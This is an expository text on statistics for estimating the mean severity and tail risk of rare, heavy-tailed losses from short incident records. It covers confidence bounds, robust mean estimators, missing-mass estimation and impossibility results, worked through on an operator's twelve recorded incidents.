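The Markov course notes describe one way to compute a lower limit on the mean. With 95 percent confidence, the true share of losses at or below any given size exceeds the observed share by at most √(ln 20/(2n)), which is 0.353 for twelve incidents. The lowest mean consistent with this bound comes from moving the top 35.3 percent of the probability to zero, which removes the operator's four largest losses and part of the fifth. The lower limit is then 1.48 million dollars, and it would be the same if the largest loss had been 110 billion dollars instead of 110 million.

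Zhu and Duchi (2026) prove in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* that a much stronger method is valid. The method tests whether the mean could be as low as m by considering a gambler who starts with 1 dollar and stakes a fixed fraction t of current wealth on each incident. Each dollar staked returns x/m dollars when the loss is x, so the gambler's final wealth is the product of the terms 1 − t + tx/m over all the incidents. If the true mean is m or less, each dollar staked returns at most 1 dollar on average, so the expected final wealth is at most 1 dollar. By Markov's inequality, the chance of ending with 20 dollars or more is at most 5 percent.

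This argument requires the gambler to choose t in advance. Choosing the most profitable t after seeing the losses would normally invalidate the 5 percent figure, but Zhu and Duchi prove that the figure still holds here, confirming a conjecture from 2003. For the operator's record, the best t gives the gambler at least 20 dollars for every m up to about 4.2 million. The lower limit on mean severity is therefore about 4.2 million dollars, more than five times Markov's bound and over a quarter of the naive estimate.

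On such data, a t-based lower limit can fall when the largest loss is higher, because the higher loss increases the standard deviation more than the mean. For the operator's record, the limit is −1.1 million dollars, which is useless. If the largest loss had been 30 million instead of 110 million, the limit would have been 2.8 million. Gat's method, which also starts from limits on the whole distribution, never has this problem.

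Gat tried the method on a disputed 2006 survey of violent deaths in Iraq, using counts from 47 clusters of 40 households. The average was 6.4 deaths per cluster. The usual normal approximation gave a 97.5 percent lower limit of 4.0, and the better of Gat's two versions gave 2.8. In this case, getting a guarantee without any tail condition lowered the limit by less than a third.

Lower limits on expected harm can support safety spending. The operator lost 180 million dollars in total, so Markov's inequality puts the expected harm at no less than 9 million in six years, or 1.5 million a year. A measure that halves the harm would save at least 0.75 million a year. With HSE's multiplier of 3, the operator would have to spend up to 2.25 million a year on it, whatever the shape of the tail. But the record alone can never show that a measure is too expensive, because it puts no upper limit on what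 the measure might save.

### When losses have a limit

Real harms always have a limit. *You can't estimate the mean* (2022), a blog post about the theorem, asks whether anyone has ever measured a quantity for which they would accept any result, however large. The existence of a limit is a fair objection to the theorem as stated, because a cap on losses also caps their mean and so violates the second condition.

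But a very large cap changes little in practice. The two-point hazard never does more than 100,000 units of harm, but an analyst who knew this would still see twenty 1s in 98 percent of samples.

Suppose the operator knows only that no incident can cost more than 10 billion dollars. If we mix a 5 percent chance of a 10 billion dollar loss into the true distribution of losses, whatever it is, the mean of the mixture is at least 500 million dollars. The chance that twelve incidents include no draw from the added part is 0.95¹², or 54 percent, and records with no such draw are distributed like records from the original distribution. An upper limit that is valid at 95 percent confidence for every distribution under the cap can fall below 500 million dollars in at most 5 percent of records from the mixture. It can therefore fall below 500 million dollars in at most 5/54, or about 9 percent, of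 records from the original distribution.

Even if the operator's true risk were tiny, a valid upper limit on mean severity would be at least 500 million dollars in more than nine records out of ten, over thirty times the naive estimate. The calculation assumes a 5 percent chance of such a loss per incident, or one every ten years, which is not absurdly rare. With a cap of 100 billion dollars, the minimum would rise to 5 billion.

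The blog post gives two other ways to avoid this problem. One is to estimate the median, which rare values hardly affect. The operator's median loss is 3.5 million dollars, and it would still be 3.5 million if the largest loss had been 110 billion. Because the median is so insensitive to rare losses, it can't replace the mean in a calculation of expected harm. The other way is to rule out very rare values by assuming that every kind of loss has at least some stated probability. A large enough sample would then contain all of them, but according to the post, rare things are common in practice.

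A cap is most useful when it is close to the losses already seen. If contracts limited the operator's loss to 200 million dollars per incident, then by the argument above the upper limit would have to be at least 10 million dollars, which is less than the naive estimate. Guaranteeing an estimate of the mean within a factor would still take more incidents when the cap is larger relative to the mean.

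## Conditions that make the average estimable

To put an upper limit on the average harm, the operator has to make an assumption that limits how much very rare, very large losses add to the mean. Several assumptions do this, and they differ in what they exclude and how many incidents they require. Suppose the operator wants its estimate of the mean severity to be within 50 percent of the true value with 95 percent probability, so that ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05.

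### A cap on the loss

The strongest assumption is that no incident can cost more than a known amount B, for example because a contract limits the damages. The Chernoff bound for counts then extends to losses. Between 0 and B, the curve e^(tX/B) lies on or below the straight line joining its endpoints, so its mean is at most 1 + (μ/B)(e^t − 1). This is the same expression as for a trial that ends in an incident with probability μ/B. The rest of the proof goes through as before and gives

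n ≥ 3(B/μ) ln(2/δ)/ε².

The worst case is a hazard that costs either nothing or the full B, since estimating its mean amounts to counting rare full-size losses.

With the operator's ε and δ, n is about 44 times B/μ. If the true mean severity is $15 million and the cap is $10 billion, the operator needs about 29,500 incidents, which would take nearly 15,000 years at 2 a year. A cap of $200 million reduces this to about 590 incidents, or almost 300 years.

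Multiplying both sides of the formula by μ shows that the expected total loss has to be about 44 times the cap, or about 30 times with the unsimplified Chernoff expression. The operator's total is only 1.6 times its largest loss, and the cap can't be below that loss, so the total is at most 1.6 times the cap, far short of either requirement.

The formula depends on μ, which is unknown, but the stopping rule of Dagum, Karp, Luby and Ross works without knowing μ, for capped losses as well as for counts. The operator divides each loss by the cap and keeps recording until the fractions add up to about 65. It then divides this threshold by the number of incidents and multiplies by the cap to get its estimate.

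### A bound on the relative variance

A cap alone doesn't determine how often losses come near it, so the formula has to allow for the worst case. A bound on the relative variance c² limits how rare an important loss can be. Suppose a loss of a particular size has probability p and supplies a fraction s of the mean μ. Its size is sμ/p, and it contributes s²μ²/p to the average of X². That average equals (1 + c²)μ², so p must be at least s²/(1 + c²).

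The operator's record has a c² of 3.9, or about 4.3 with the usual correction for estimating the mean from the same data (dividing by 11 instead of 12). If the true value were 4.3, a loss that accounted for half the mean would have to occur in at least 4.7 percent of incidents, or about once every ten years.

The simplest guarantee comes from *Chebyshev's inequality*, which is Markov's inequality applied to the squared error. The average of n independent losses has relative variance c²/n, so

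P(|X̄ − μ| > εμ) ≤ c²/(nε²),

and n = c²/(ε²δ) incidents are enough. For c² = 4.3 this is about 342 incidents, or 171 years of records. If the sample mean followed a normal distribution, about 66 incidents would do.

Chebyshev's inequality requires a large sample when δ is small, because n grows in proportion to 1/δ. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, explain that the plain average cannot do much better when the analyst knows only the variance, because a single exceptional loss can throw the average far off.

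With the *median-of-means* estimator, the number of incidents needed grows with ln(1/δ) instead of 1/δ. The analyst splits the incidents at random into k blocks of m incidents, averages the losses in each block and takes the median of the k averages. By Chebyshev's inequality, each block average has a probability of at most 1/4 of missing μ by more than 2σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation. The median can miss by that much only if at least half of the blocks do, and by Hoeffding's inequality the probability of that is at most e^(−k/8). Setting k to 8 ln(1/δ), rounded up, makes this probability at most δ.

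For δ = 0.05, k is 24. Each block needs at least 16c² incidents, or 69, to keep 2σ/√m below half the mean, for a total of 1,656. This is nearly five times as many as Chebyshev's inequality requires for the plain average. With these constants, median-of-means needs fewer incidents than the plain average only when δ is below about 0.006.

The operator can't form 24 blocks from twelve incidents. With three blocks of four, the block containing the $110 million loss would always have the highest average, so the median would come from one of the other two. Depending on the split, the estimate would be between $2.5 million and $14 million, below the record's average of $15 million. When losses are very unequal and blocks are few, median-of-means tends to underestimate, which is the more dangerous error.

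The number of blocks depends on δ, so the analyst has to choose δ before computing the estimate. Lugosi and Mendelson prove that this can't be avoided when the analyst knows only that the variance is finite, because no single estimator then achieves this kind of accuracy at both a moderate δ and a very small one. For very short records, *Phase Transitions in Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation under $\ell_p$ Norms* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2026) shows that when n is below the order of ln(1/δ), the best achievable error grows like a power of 1/δ instead of depending on its logarithm. With two incidents the power is 1/2, the same as in Chebyshev's inequality.

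Huber (2019), in *Robust estimation of the mean with bounded relative standard deviation*, gives an estimator with much better constants. The sample mean is the number m for which the relative deviations x/m − 1 add up to zero. Huber multiplies each deviation by a small number λ and then flattens the large ones with the function

ψ(u) = u − u³/6 for u between −1 and 1, and ±5/6 beyond.

The estimate is the value of m for which the terms ψ(λ(x/m − 1)) add up to zero, with λ = ε(1 − ε²)/(c² + ε²). The number of incidents required is

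n = 2(c²/ε² + 1)/(1 − ε²) · ln(2/δ).

The proof adapts the Chernoff argument to heavy-tailed losses. The function ψ(u) is at most ln(1 + u + u²/2), so the mean of e^ψ(u) is at most 1 plus the mean of u plus half the mean of u². A bound on c² controls both means. A symmetric inequality handles errors in the other direction.

With c² = 4.3, Huber's estimator needs 179 incidents. Its λ is about 0.083, so all losses above about 13 times the estimate have the same influence on it. No loss in the operator's record is that large, and the estimate is 14.6 million dollars, close to the plain average. If the largest loss had been 110 billion dollars instead of 110 million, the plain average would have been 9.2 billion and Huber's estimate about 76 million. But such a loss would be a strong reason to doubt that c² was 4.3.

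Little improvement is possible when ε and δ are small. In a 0-or-1 trial with a rare incident, c² is about 1/p, so the lower limit that Gajek and colleagues proved for counts is about 2c² ln(1/δ)/ε². Huber's formula has the same leading term, except that its logarithm contains 2/δ instead of 1/δ.

Avoiding a serious underestimate takes fewer incidents than a two-sided guarantee. Losses are never negative, and e^(−y) ≤ 1 − y + y²/2 for every y ≥ 0, so the Chernoff argument works for the plain average in the downward direction without any flattening:

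P(X̄ ≤ (1 − ε)μ) ≤ exp(−nε²/(2(1 + c²))).

For c² = 4.3, 127 incidents are enough to keep the chance of reporting less than half the true mean below 5 percent.

| Method, with c² = 4.3 and ε = 0.5 | Incidents for δ = 0.05 | Incidents for δ = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, Chebyshev | 342 | 1.7 million |
| Median-of-means | 1,656 | 6,417 |
| Huber's estimator | 179 | 590 |
| Plain average, underestimates only | 127 | 487 |
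| Plain average if it were normally distributed | 66 | 334 |

The last column is relevant to anyone who follows Ahn and colleagues' advice to make δ as small as the probability under study. The choice of estimator then matters far more than at δ = 0.05.

### When the variance is infinite

A power-law tail with ξ between 1/2 and 1 has a finite mean but an infinite variance, so no value of c² is large enough. The analyst may still be able to assume a bound on a moment between the first and the second: the average of X^(1+α) is at most Kμ^(1+α) for some α between 0 and 1. For a power law, this moment is finite only if 1 + α is below 1/ξ. With ξ = 0.8, for example, α must be below 0.25.

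We can see what this assumption costs by asking how rare an important loss can be. Suppose a loss of s times the mean supplies a fraction ε of the mean. Its probability is ε/s, and it contributes εs^α to the moment, measured in units of μ^(1+α). This contribution can't exceed K, so s is at most (K/ε)^(1/α). The loss may therefore be so rare that the analyst expects to see it only once in

K^(1/α)/ε^((1+α)/α)

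incidents. With K = 4 and ε = 0.5, this is 16 incidents for α = 1, 128 for α = 1/2 and 8,192 for α = 1/4. For α = 0.1 it is about 2 billion. Precision also becomes more expensive. Halving ε multiplies the number of incidents by 4 when α = 1, by 8 when α = 1/2 and by 32 when α = 1/4.

Lugosi and Mendelson's survey gives the full guarantee. Let M be the average of |X − μ|^(1+α). With 8 ln(2/δ) blocks, rounded up, the error of median-of-means is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

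8 · (12 M^(1/α) ln(1/δ)/n)^(α/(1+α)).

The survey also gives a lower bound on the error, of the same form. For any estimator, there is a distribution on which the error exceeds (M^(1/α) ln(2/δ)/n)^(α/(1+α)) with probability at least δ. Both bounds shrink at the same rate as n grows, so a better estimator can improve only the constants.

If α is 1/2 and M has the value computed from the operator's record, the lower limit is about 113 incidents, while the guarantee requires about 565,000. Much of this gap arises because the proofs are designed to obtain the right rate rather than the smallest constant.

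When ξ is 1 or more, as in Chen and Wang's figures for cyber losses and nuclear accidents, no moment of this kind is finite, and the average can be estimated only if the harm is capped.

### Why the sample cannot supply c²

All these sample sizes assume that the operator knows c², K or M. Computing c² from the record is circular, because the result is accurate only if the record contains the rare losses that make c² large. The operator needs c² to judge whether the record is large enough to contain them.

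For the two-point hazard from the previous section, an analyst whose sample missed the large loss would estimate c² as zero and conclude from Chebyshev's formula that no more data was needed. The true c² is about 979, close to one over the probability of the large loss. With that value, Chebyshev's formula requires about 78,000 incidents and Huber's about 38,500.

The chance that n incidents contain no large loss is about e^(−n/c²), so an analyst has to record on the order of c² incidents, or about a thousand in this example, before the sample is likely to show that c² is large.

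The c² computed from a short record can't be large, even if the record contains a huge loss. The sum of the squares of non-negative numbers is at most the square of their sum, so the c² computed from n losses never exceeds n. The operator's twelve incidents could not have given a c² above 12, whatever the hazard.

The *lognormal* distribution shows how much an error in c² matters. The logarithm of a lognormal loss follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the loss has relative variance c² = e^(σ²) − 1. All its moments, including the variance, are finite for every σ.

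| σ of the logarithm | c² | Incidents, Chebyshev | Incidents, Huber |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 137 | 78 |
| 2 | 53.6 | 4,288 | 2,119 |
| 3 | 8,102 | 648,000 | 319,000 |

The logarithms of the operator's losses have a standard deviation of 1.46. If the losses were lognormal, the exact 95 percent interval for σ would be 1.04 to 2.48, which puts c² between 1.9 and 480. Chebyshev's formula would then require from about 150 to 38,000 incidents. Even an analyst who is sure the losses are lognormal can't tell from this record how many incidents would be enough.

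The same circularity undermines procedures that monitor the sample variance and stop when it looks small enough. Bayer, Hoel and colleagues (2013), in *On non-asymptotic optimal stopping criteria in Monte Carlo simulations*, tested a typical one. It starts with 32 draws and uses the sample variance and a normal approximation to estimate the chance that the average is off by more than a set absolute tolerance. It doubles the number of draws and repeats the estimate until this chance is δ or lower, then draws a fresh sample of the final size and reports its average.

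The rule met its guarantee for uniform and exponential draws. For draws from a power law with ξ of about 0.32, it failed at up to 3.5 times the allowed rate, δ, and for draws from a normal-inverse Gaussian distribution, which is also heavy-tailed, at up to 12 times that rate. Both distributions have a finite variance, and the power law's tail is far lighter than those Chen and Wang report for cyber losses. A first sample that happens to contain no large values has a small variance, so the rule tends to stop early when the sample represents the tail most poorly.

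Bayer and colleagues also ran a version that used the true variance of the power law instead of the sample variance. It still failed more often than δ when δ was much smaller than the tolerance, because the average of a finite sample does not follow a normal distribution. They then designed a rule that also uses the third and fourth moments of the sample. In their tests, its failure rate was at most 0.76 of δ for the two heavy-tailed distributions and 0.97 of δ for uniform draws, but they do not prove that it always stays below δ.

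When values have a known upper limit, an initial sample can be used to decide how many more draws are needed to estimate the average. Narayanan, Rozhoň and colleagues (2024), in *Instance-Optimality in I/O-Efficient Sampling and Sequential Estimation*, analyse a two-phase method for values between 0 and 1 and an allowed absolute error η. The first phase takes a number of draws proportional to 1/η and computes their variance v. The second phase takes a number of draws proportional to 1/η + v/η² and reports the average.

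If the true variance is below η, the minimum of order 1/η is enough for the second phase, however badly the first phase estimated the variance. If the true variance is above η, the first phase is large enough to estimate it reasonably well, because keeping values between 0 and 1 limits how much a rare draw can add to the variance. For the operator, with a cap of 10 billion dollars and an allowed error of 7.5 million, 1/η is 1,333. The minimum sample is therefore some multiple of 1,333 incidents, so the method can't start with twelve. If the losses vary little, it may stop far short of the 29,500 incidents that the cap alone requires.

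### A bound on kurtosis

Without a cap, we can also trust the sample variance if we assume a bound on the *kurtosis*, the average of (X − μ)⁴ divided by σ⁴. The kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when rare values account for much of the variance. *Guaranteed Conservative Fixed Width Confidence Intervals Via Monte Carlo Sampling* (Hickernell, Jiang and colleagues, 2012) builds a two-stage method on this assumption.

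The number of draws needed to estimate the variance depends on the kurtosis, κ, just as the number needed to estimate the mean depends on c². For a large sample of n draws, the relative variance of the sample variance is about (κ − 1)/n. An analyst who has a bound on κ can therefore calculate how many draws it takes to estimate the variance within a given factor.

The first stage takes that many draws, computes their variance and multiplies it by a safety factor, so that the result is very likely to be above the true variance. The second stage treats this inflated figure as the true variance and calculates how many new draws are needed to estimate the mean. It calculates this number from Chebyshev's inequality and from the *Berry–Esseen inequality*, which limits how far the distribution of an average can be from a normal distribution, and uses the smaller result.

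Hickernell and colleagues suggest a safety factor of 1.21 for the variance. For a 99 percent guarantee, the first stage then takes 6,593 draws if the kurtosis is at most 2, 59,311 if it is at most 10 and 652,417 if it is at most 100. With a 95 percent guarantee and a safety factor of 2, the operator would need only about 154(κ − 1) incidents for the first stage. If the kurtosis is at most 10, that is nearly 1,400 incidents before the operator could begin to estimate the mean.

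Hickernell and colleagues argue that a kurtosis bound is more reasonable than a variance bound because kurtosis doesn't depend on the unit of measurement. A variance bound that holds when losses are measured in millions of dollars can fail when they are measured in dollars. They also point out that overstating the variance by a factor of 100 multiplies the number of samples needed by 100, while overstating the kurtosis by the same factor adds few samples relative to the total when the second stage is very large. This second advantage applies to computer simulations but not to someone who has to wait for incidents, because the first stage alone requires too many of them, and that number grows in proportion to the kurtosis bound.

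The guarantee is for absolute error. Jiang's *Guaranteed Adaptive Monte Carlo Methods for Estimating Means of Random Variables* extends the approach to relative error. Bayer and colleagues tested the two-stage method on the normal-inverse Gaussian distribution on which the simple rule had failed so often, and gave it the exact kurtosis, which was above 120. Its failure rate was less than a thousandth of δ, but it took about 25 times as much computing time as the simple rule.

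A bound on kurtosis also rules out more distributions than a bound on c² does, since the fourth moment of a power law is finite only if ξ is below 1/4. The operator can't get the bound from its record, because the kurtosis of twelve numbers never exceeds about 10.1, whatever distribution they came from. The operator's losses have a kurtosis of 8.7, close to this maximum. The two-point hazard has a kurtosis of about 998, but a sample that missed its large loss would have zero variance, so its kurtosis would be undefined.

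### A small-ball condition

The weakest of these assumptions concerns ordinary losses instead of extreme ones. A *small-ball condition* requires that a loss reach a fixed fraction θ of the mean with at least a fixed probability q:

P(X ≥ θμ) ≥ q.

This condition rules out hazards whose mean comes almost entirely from very rare losses. The two-point hazard fails it unless θ or q is tiny, because only one incident in a thousand causes a loss of at least 1 percent of the mean.

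*Extending the scope of the small-ball method* (2017) states the condition relative to the square root of the average of X² and notes that it does not require a well-behaved tail. The guarantee is therefore one-sided. If a fair share of losses reach θμ, the sample average is unlikely to be far below μ, but one enormous loss can still push it far above. According to *Learning without Concentration* (2014), such conditions can hold for heavy-tailed quantities whose averages show no useful two-sided concentration.

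A lower bound on the sample average in terms of the true mean also gives an upper limit on the true mean, which the data alone could not provide. Suppose the operator is confident that at least a quarter of incidents cost half the mean or more, so θ = 1/2 and q = 1/4. The chance that all twelve losses are below half the mean is at most 0.75¹², or 3.2 percent. So with at least 95 percent confidence, the largest loss is at least half the mean, and the mean is at most twice the largest loss, or 220 million dollars.

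The method of Zhu and Duchi gave a lower limit of 4.2 million dollars, so the operator can say, with a combined confidence of at least 90 percent, that the mean is between 4.2 and 220 million. The upper end is more than fifty times the lower end. More incidents would narrow this range only up to a point. Even an unlimited record could not rule out a mean of twice the upper quartile of the losses, because a very rare, enormous loss could raise the mean that high without violating the condition.

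The small-ball condition can hold when the variance is infinite. If losses follow a pure power law above some minimum with ξ = 0.8, about 32 percent of them are at least half the mean, so twelve incidents would almost always include at least one that large.

A bound on c² implies a small-ball condition through the *Paley–Zygmund inequality*. *A Simple Non-Stationary Mean Ergodic Theorem* (2022) gives a short proof. Losses below θμ contribute at most θμ to the mean. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the rest contribute at most the square root of E[X²] · P(X ≥ θμ). These contributions add up to μ, and E[X²] equals (1 + c²)μ², so

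P(X ≥ θμ) ≥ (1 − θ)²/(1 + c²).

With c² = 4.3 and θ = 1/2, the right-hand side is 4.7 percent. The losses from all twelve incidents could then have up to a 56 percent chance of falling below half the mean, so this value of q gives the operator no 95 percent limit. The operator would need 62 incidents to be 95 percent confident that the largest loss was at least half the mean.

The operator can't confirm its choice of q = 1/4 by counting the losses above half the mean, because it doesn't know the mean. If it uses the record's average of 15 million dollars instead, four of its twelve losses exceed half of that, so q appears to be about a third. But a thirteenth incident costing 10 billion dollars would raise the average so much that only that loss would exceed half of it.

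## The chance of an event worse than any yet seen

The conditions in the previous section limit how much very rare losses can add to the average. An operator may also want to know how likely the next incident is to be worse than the 110 million dollar loss, the largest in its record. This question is narrower than estimating the mean because it doesn't require knowing how much worse that incident would be. Simple counting can't answer it, however, since none of the twelve recorded losses exceeds the largest one.

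### Outcomes missing from the sample

The general problem comes from ecology, where a naturalist who has caught n animals wants to know the probability that the next one will belong to a new species. This probability is the *missing mass*, the total probability of all outcomes not in the sample. It depends on the sample as well as on the distribution.

The usual estimate of the chance that the next observation has a new outcome is the *Good–Turing estimator*, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. It is the share of observations whose outcome occurs exactly once in the sample. Suppose again that the operator's twelve incidents have four causes, responsible for 1, 1, 2 and 8 incidents. Two incidents have a cause that occurs only once, so the estimated chance that the next incident has a new cause is 2/12, or 17 percent. At 2 incidents a year, a new cause would appear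 about once every three years.

This works because, if we set one incident aside, its cause is missing from the other eleven exactly when that cause occurs once in the full record. The Good–Turing estimate is the fraction of incidents for which this is true, so on average it equals the missing mass of a sample of eleven. Ohannessian and Dahleh (2012) state in *Rare Probability Estimation under Regularly Varying Heavy Tails* that its bias as an estimate for the full sample never exceeds 1/n, whatever the distribution.

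This guarantee is additive, as are some others. *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) cites a bound under which the missing mass exceeds its mean by at most √(ln(1/δ)/n), with probability at least 1 − δ. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) gives a new proof that leaving out one observation at a time controls the additive error. With δ = 0.05, the margin in the first bound is 0.5 for twelve incidents, which is too wide to be useful. For 12,000 incidents it is 0.016, which is still too wide if the missing mass is small. The estimate can also be zero. If each of the four causes had produced three incidents, no cause would have occurred only once, and the operator would conclude that a new cause was impossible.

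The operator wants to know the chance that the next loss will exceed the largest so far. The missing mass is instead the chance that the next loss will be any new amount, large or small. Seven of the operator's twelve losses occur once when recorded in whole millions of dollars, which gives an estimate of 58 percent. If the losses were recorded to the cent, all twelve would probably differ and the estimate would be 100 percent. Both estimates are reasonable, because the next loss will probably be a new amount, such as 6 million dollars.

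If losses are independent draws from one continuous distribution, then by symmetry each of the first thirteen is equally likely to be the largest, so the thirteenth has a 1/13 chance of exceeding the first twelve. By the same reasoning, the next twelve incidents have an even chance of including a loss larger than any of the first twelve. These predictions hold whatever the shape of the tail. *Bayesian Estimation of Extreme Quantiles and the Exceedance Distribution for Paretian Tails* (Johnston, 2025) cites a 1950 paper by Gumbel and von Schelling for such predictions.

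But 1/13 is an average over all the records that the hazard could have produced. In some of them the largest loss is so extreme that hardly anything could exceed it, and in others it is quite ordinary. Write W for the actual chance of exceeding the largest loss in a given record. W is above w only if all n losses fall below the level that a loss exceeds with probability w, so

P(W > w) = (1 − w)ⁿ.

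With twelve incidents, W, the chance that the next incident is worse than any yet seen, is between 0.2 and 26 percent in 95 percent of records. The upper limit is about 126 times the lower one. With a million incidents, both limits are far smaller, but their ratio is still about 146. The best single guess is within a factor of two of W in 49 percent of records of twelve incidents and in 47 percent of very long records, so more incidents don't make the guess more accurate in relative terms. To do better, the analyst has to use the sizes of the losses to work out how the tail continues.

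### No estimator works for every distribution

*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2019) proves that no estimator can learn the missing mass for every distribution, so some assumption about the distribution is needed. An estimator *learns* the missing mass for a distribution if, for every ε and δ, its relative error is below ε with probability above 1 − δ once the sample is large enough. The required sample size may depend on the distribution.

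A weaker version of the result is easy to prove. Take one hazard whose usual outcome has probability 1 − 1/n², and another whose usual outcome has probability 1 − 1/(100n²). For n = 12, the probabilities of anything unusual are 1/144 and 1/14,400. Twelve draws all give the usual outcome 92 percent of the time for the first hazard and 99.9 percent of the time for the second. In those cases the estimator has to give the same answer for both hazards, although their true missing masses differ by a factor of 100. The best compromise, 1/1,440, is still wrong by a factor of ten for each.

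This argument uses a different pair of hazards for each n, so it does not rule out learning about any one hazard as the sample grows. If a hazard's mean is finite, the sample average approaches it. The missing mass is harder to learn because it shrinks as the sample grows, so each new observation also changes the quantity to be estimated.

Mossel and Ohannessian construct a single hazard on which a given estimator keeps failing. They start with a *geometric distribution*, in which the first outcome has probability 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. They leave the first outcome unchanged and split each later one into a pair, giving one member a quarter of that outcome's probability and the other three quarters. This produces a family of "dithered" geometric distributions, which differ only in which member of each pair gets the larger share.

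Suppose a sample contains only the first outcome and the first member of the first pair. The pair has a total probability of 1/4, and so do all the later pairs together. If the sampled member has probability 1/16, its partner has 3/16 and the missing mass is 3/16 + 1/4 = 7/16. If the sampled member has probability 3/16, its partner has 1/16 and the missing mass is 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. Both distributions can produce this sample, so any estimate based on it is wrong by at least a sixth of the true value for one of them.

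The same thing happens further down the tail. If the sample contains everything up to the first member of pair k and nothing beyond it, the missing mass has two possible values, again in the ratio 7 to 5, depending on how that pair is split. The proof uses samples of 6.5 × 2ᵏ draws (13, 26, 52 and so on). In a sample of that size, the first member of pair k occurs 0.8 times on average if it has the smaller share and 2.4 times if it has the larger, which is too few to show reliably which share it has.

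The proof then uses a *coupling*, which generates one sample from each distribution so that the two samples are often identical. Mossel and Ohannessian show that, at every stage, the samples have at least a 2 in 10,000 chance of being identical and stopping exactly at the first member of pair k. An estimator that was almost always accurate for both distributions would have to be accurate for both in some of these cases, which is impossible.

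For any estimator, we can therefore choose the split of the first pair to make it fail at 13 draws, then the split of the second pair to make it fail at 26, and so on. This gives one fixed distribution on which the estimator fails at infinitely many sample sizes, even if its designer knew that the distribution belonged to this family.

The theorem guarantees only that the relative error exceeds 0.01 percent with a probability above 0.01 percent, and Mossel and Ohannessian did not try to improve these constants. A ratio of 7 to 5 would matter little to an operator who wanted an estimate within a factor of two.

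*On consistent and rate optimal estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2021) gives a shorter proof, with much larger errors. The proof picks the hazard at random using a *Dirichlet process*, a standard way of generating random discrete distributions. With the process chosen there, the missing mass after n draws has the distribution given above for W, whatever those draws were, so the sample provides no information about it beyond the sample's size. For any estimator, the missing mass therefore differs from the estimate by more than 10 percent of the estimate at least 78 percent of the time. This failure rate is an average over hazards, and an average cannot exceed the worst case, so for each estimator there is at least one fixed hazard on which the failure rate keeps returning to roughly that level, however large the sample becomes.

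The impossibility result also applies to estimating the chance of a loss larger than any yet observed. In the dithered construction, every missing outcome is larger than the sample maximum, so the missing mass equals the chance of exceeding that maximum. Mossel and Ohannessian extend the theorem to continuous distributions by showing that an estimator for continuous tails could be turned into an estimator for discrete tails, and no such discrete estimator can exist.

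### How a heavy tail helps

The estimators fail because a sample contains too little information about the outcomes just beyond its range. For a geometric distribution with ratio 1/2, the expected number of outcomes that occur exactly once is about 1.4 in any large sample. Nearly one sample in five has no such outcomes, and the Good–Turing estimate is then zero. Ohannessian and Dahleh proved that the estimator fails for such distributions.

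They also proved that under regular variation, the ratio of the Good–Turing estimate to the missing mass approaches 1 as the number of observations n increases. For discrete outcomes, their condition is that the number of outcomes with probability at least x grows like x^(−b) as x falls, up to a slowly changing factor, for some b between 0 and 1. The number of outcomes that occur exactly once then grows like n^b.

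As with the rate of incidents, the estimate has a small relative error when the count is large. Ohannessian and Dahleh's bound on how far the missing mass deviates from its mean resembles the Chernoff bound for a rate, with n^b in place of the expected number of incidents. The relative error of Good–Turing shrinks like n^(−b/2), and Ayed and colleagues prove that no estimator can improve on this rate of convergence for all power laws with the same b.

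A heavy tail therefore makes the chance of something new easier to estimate but the mean harder to estimate. A heavy-tailed hazard often produces rare outcomes, each of them different, so a sample contains many that occur only once. We can use the number of these outcomes to estimate the total probability of those not yet seen. The mean, however, depends as much on the sizes of losses as on their probabilities, and this number doesn't measure how large the unseen losses are.

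If losses follow a power law with tail index ξ and are rounded to whole millions, then b = ξ/(1 + ξ). The table shows how many times more incidents it takes to halve the relative error.

| Tail index ξ | b | To halve the error in the chance of an unseen amount | To halve the error in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 1,024 times | 4 times |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 23 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 0.50 | 16 times | impossible, infinite mean |
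| 1.5 | 0.60 | 10 times | impossible, infinite mean |

Regular variation is sufficient for Good–Turing to work, but not necessary. Mossel and Ohannessian cite a result showing that it also works if the expected number of outcomes seen once grows without limit and the expected number seen twice grows no faster. Some tails lighter than any power law meet both conditions, but they must be heavier than geometric.

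Ohannessian and Dahleh show that Good–Turing amounts to fitting a tail, although it may look free of assumptions. The number of outcomes seen once, divided by the number of distinct outcomes, estimates b. In the example with four causes, this is 2/4, or 0.5. Multiplying it by the number of distinct causes per incident, 4/12, gives the Good–Turing estimate of 1/6 again. This estimate is reliable only if the tail continues as the fit implies.

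Knowing the family of distributions also removes the barrier, even for a light tail. If the analyst knows that the distribution is exactly geometric, only one number is unknown. Mossel and Ohannessian prove that estimating this number from the sample and computing the missing mass from it works for every geometric distribution. The analyst can use the common outcomes to estimate the probabilities of the rare ones because the assumed formula links them. But in the dithered family, the analyst can't infer how the next pair is split from how the first hundred are split.

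### Fitting a curve above a threshold

For loss sizes, analysts usually assume a formula for the tail only. They choose a threshold u and split the probability into two factors:

P(X > x) = P(X > u) · P(X > x | X > u).

The first factor comes from counting, since several losses exceed u. The second comes from a curve fitted to those losses, which analysts call *threshold exceedances*. The usual curve is the *generalized Pareto distribution*:

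P(X > x | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξ(x − u)/β)^(−1/ξ).

Here β sets the scale and ξ is the tail index. The curve becomes an exponential when ξ is zero and the pure power law (u/x)^(1/ξ) when β equals ξu.

The justification is the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem. Moriyama (2024) explains in *On tail inference in iid settings with nonnegative extreme value index* that the distribution of the excess over the threshold u approaches a generalized Pareto distribution as u rises towards the highest possible loss. The theorem requires that the sample maximum, suitably rescaled, converge to a limiting distribution as the sample grows, which holds for most commonly used distributions.

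A theorem about a limit does not determine how high u has to be in practice. A dithered tail never becomes smooth enough for the theorem to apply, because its steps continue forever. *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models* (2015) objects that, to its authors' knowledge, every existing method relies on choosing a parametric curve. Plots can guide the choice, but it is still subjective and needs a lot of data in the tail.

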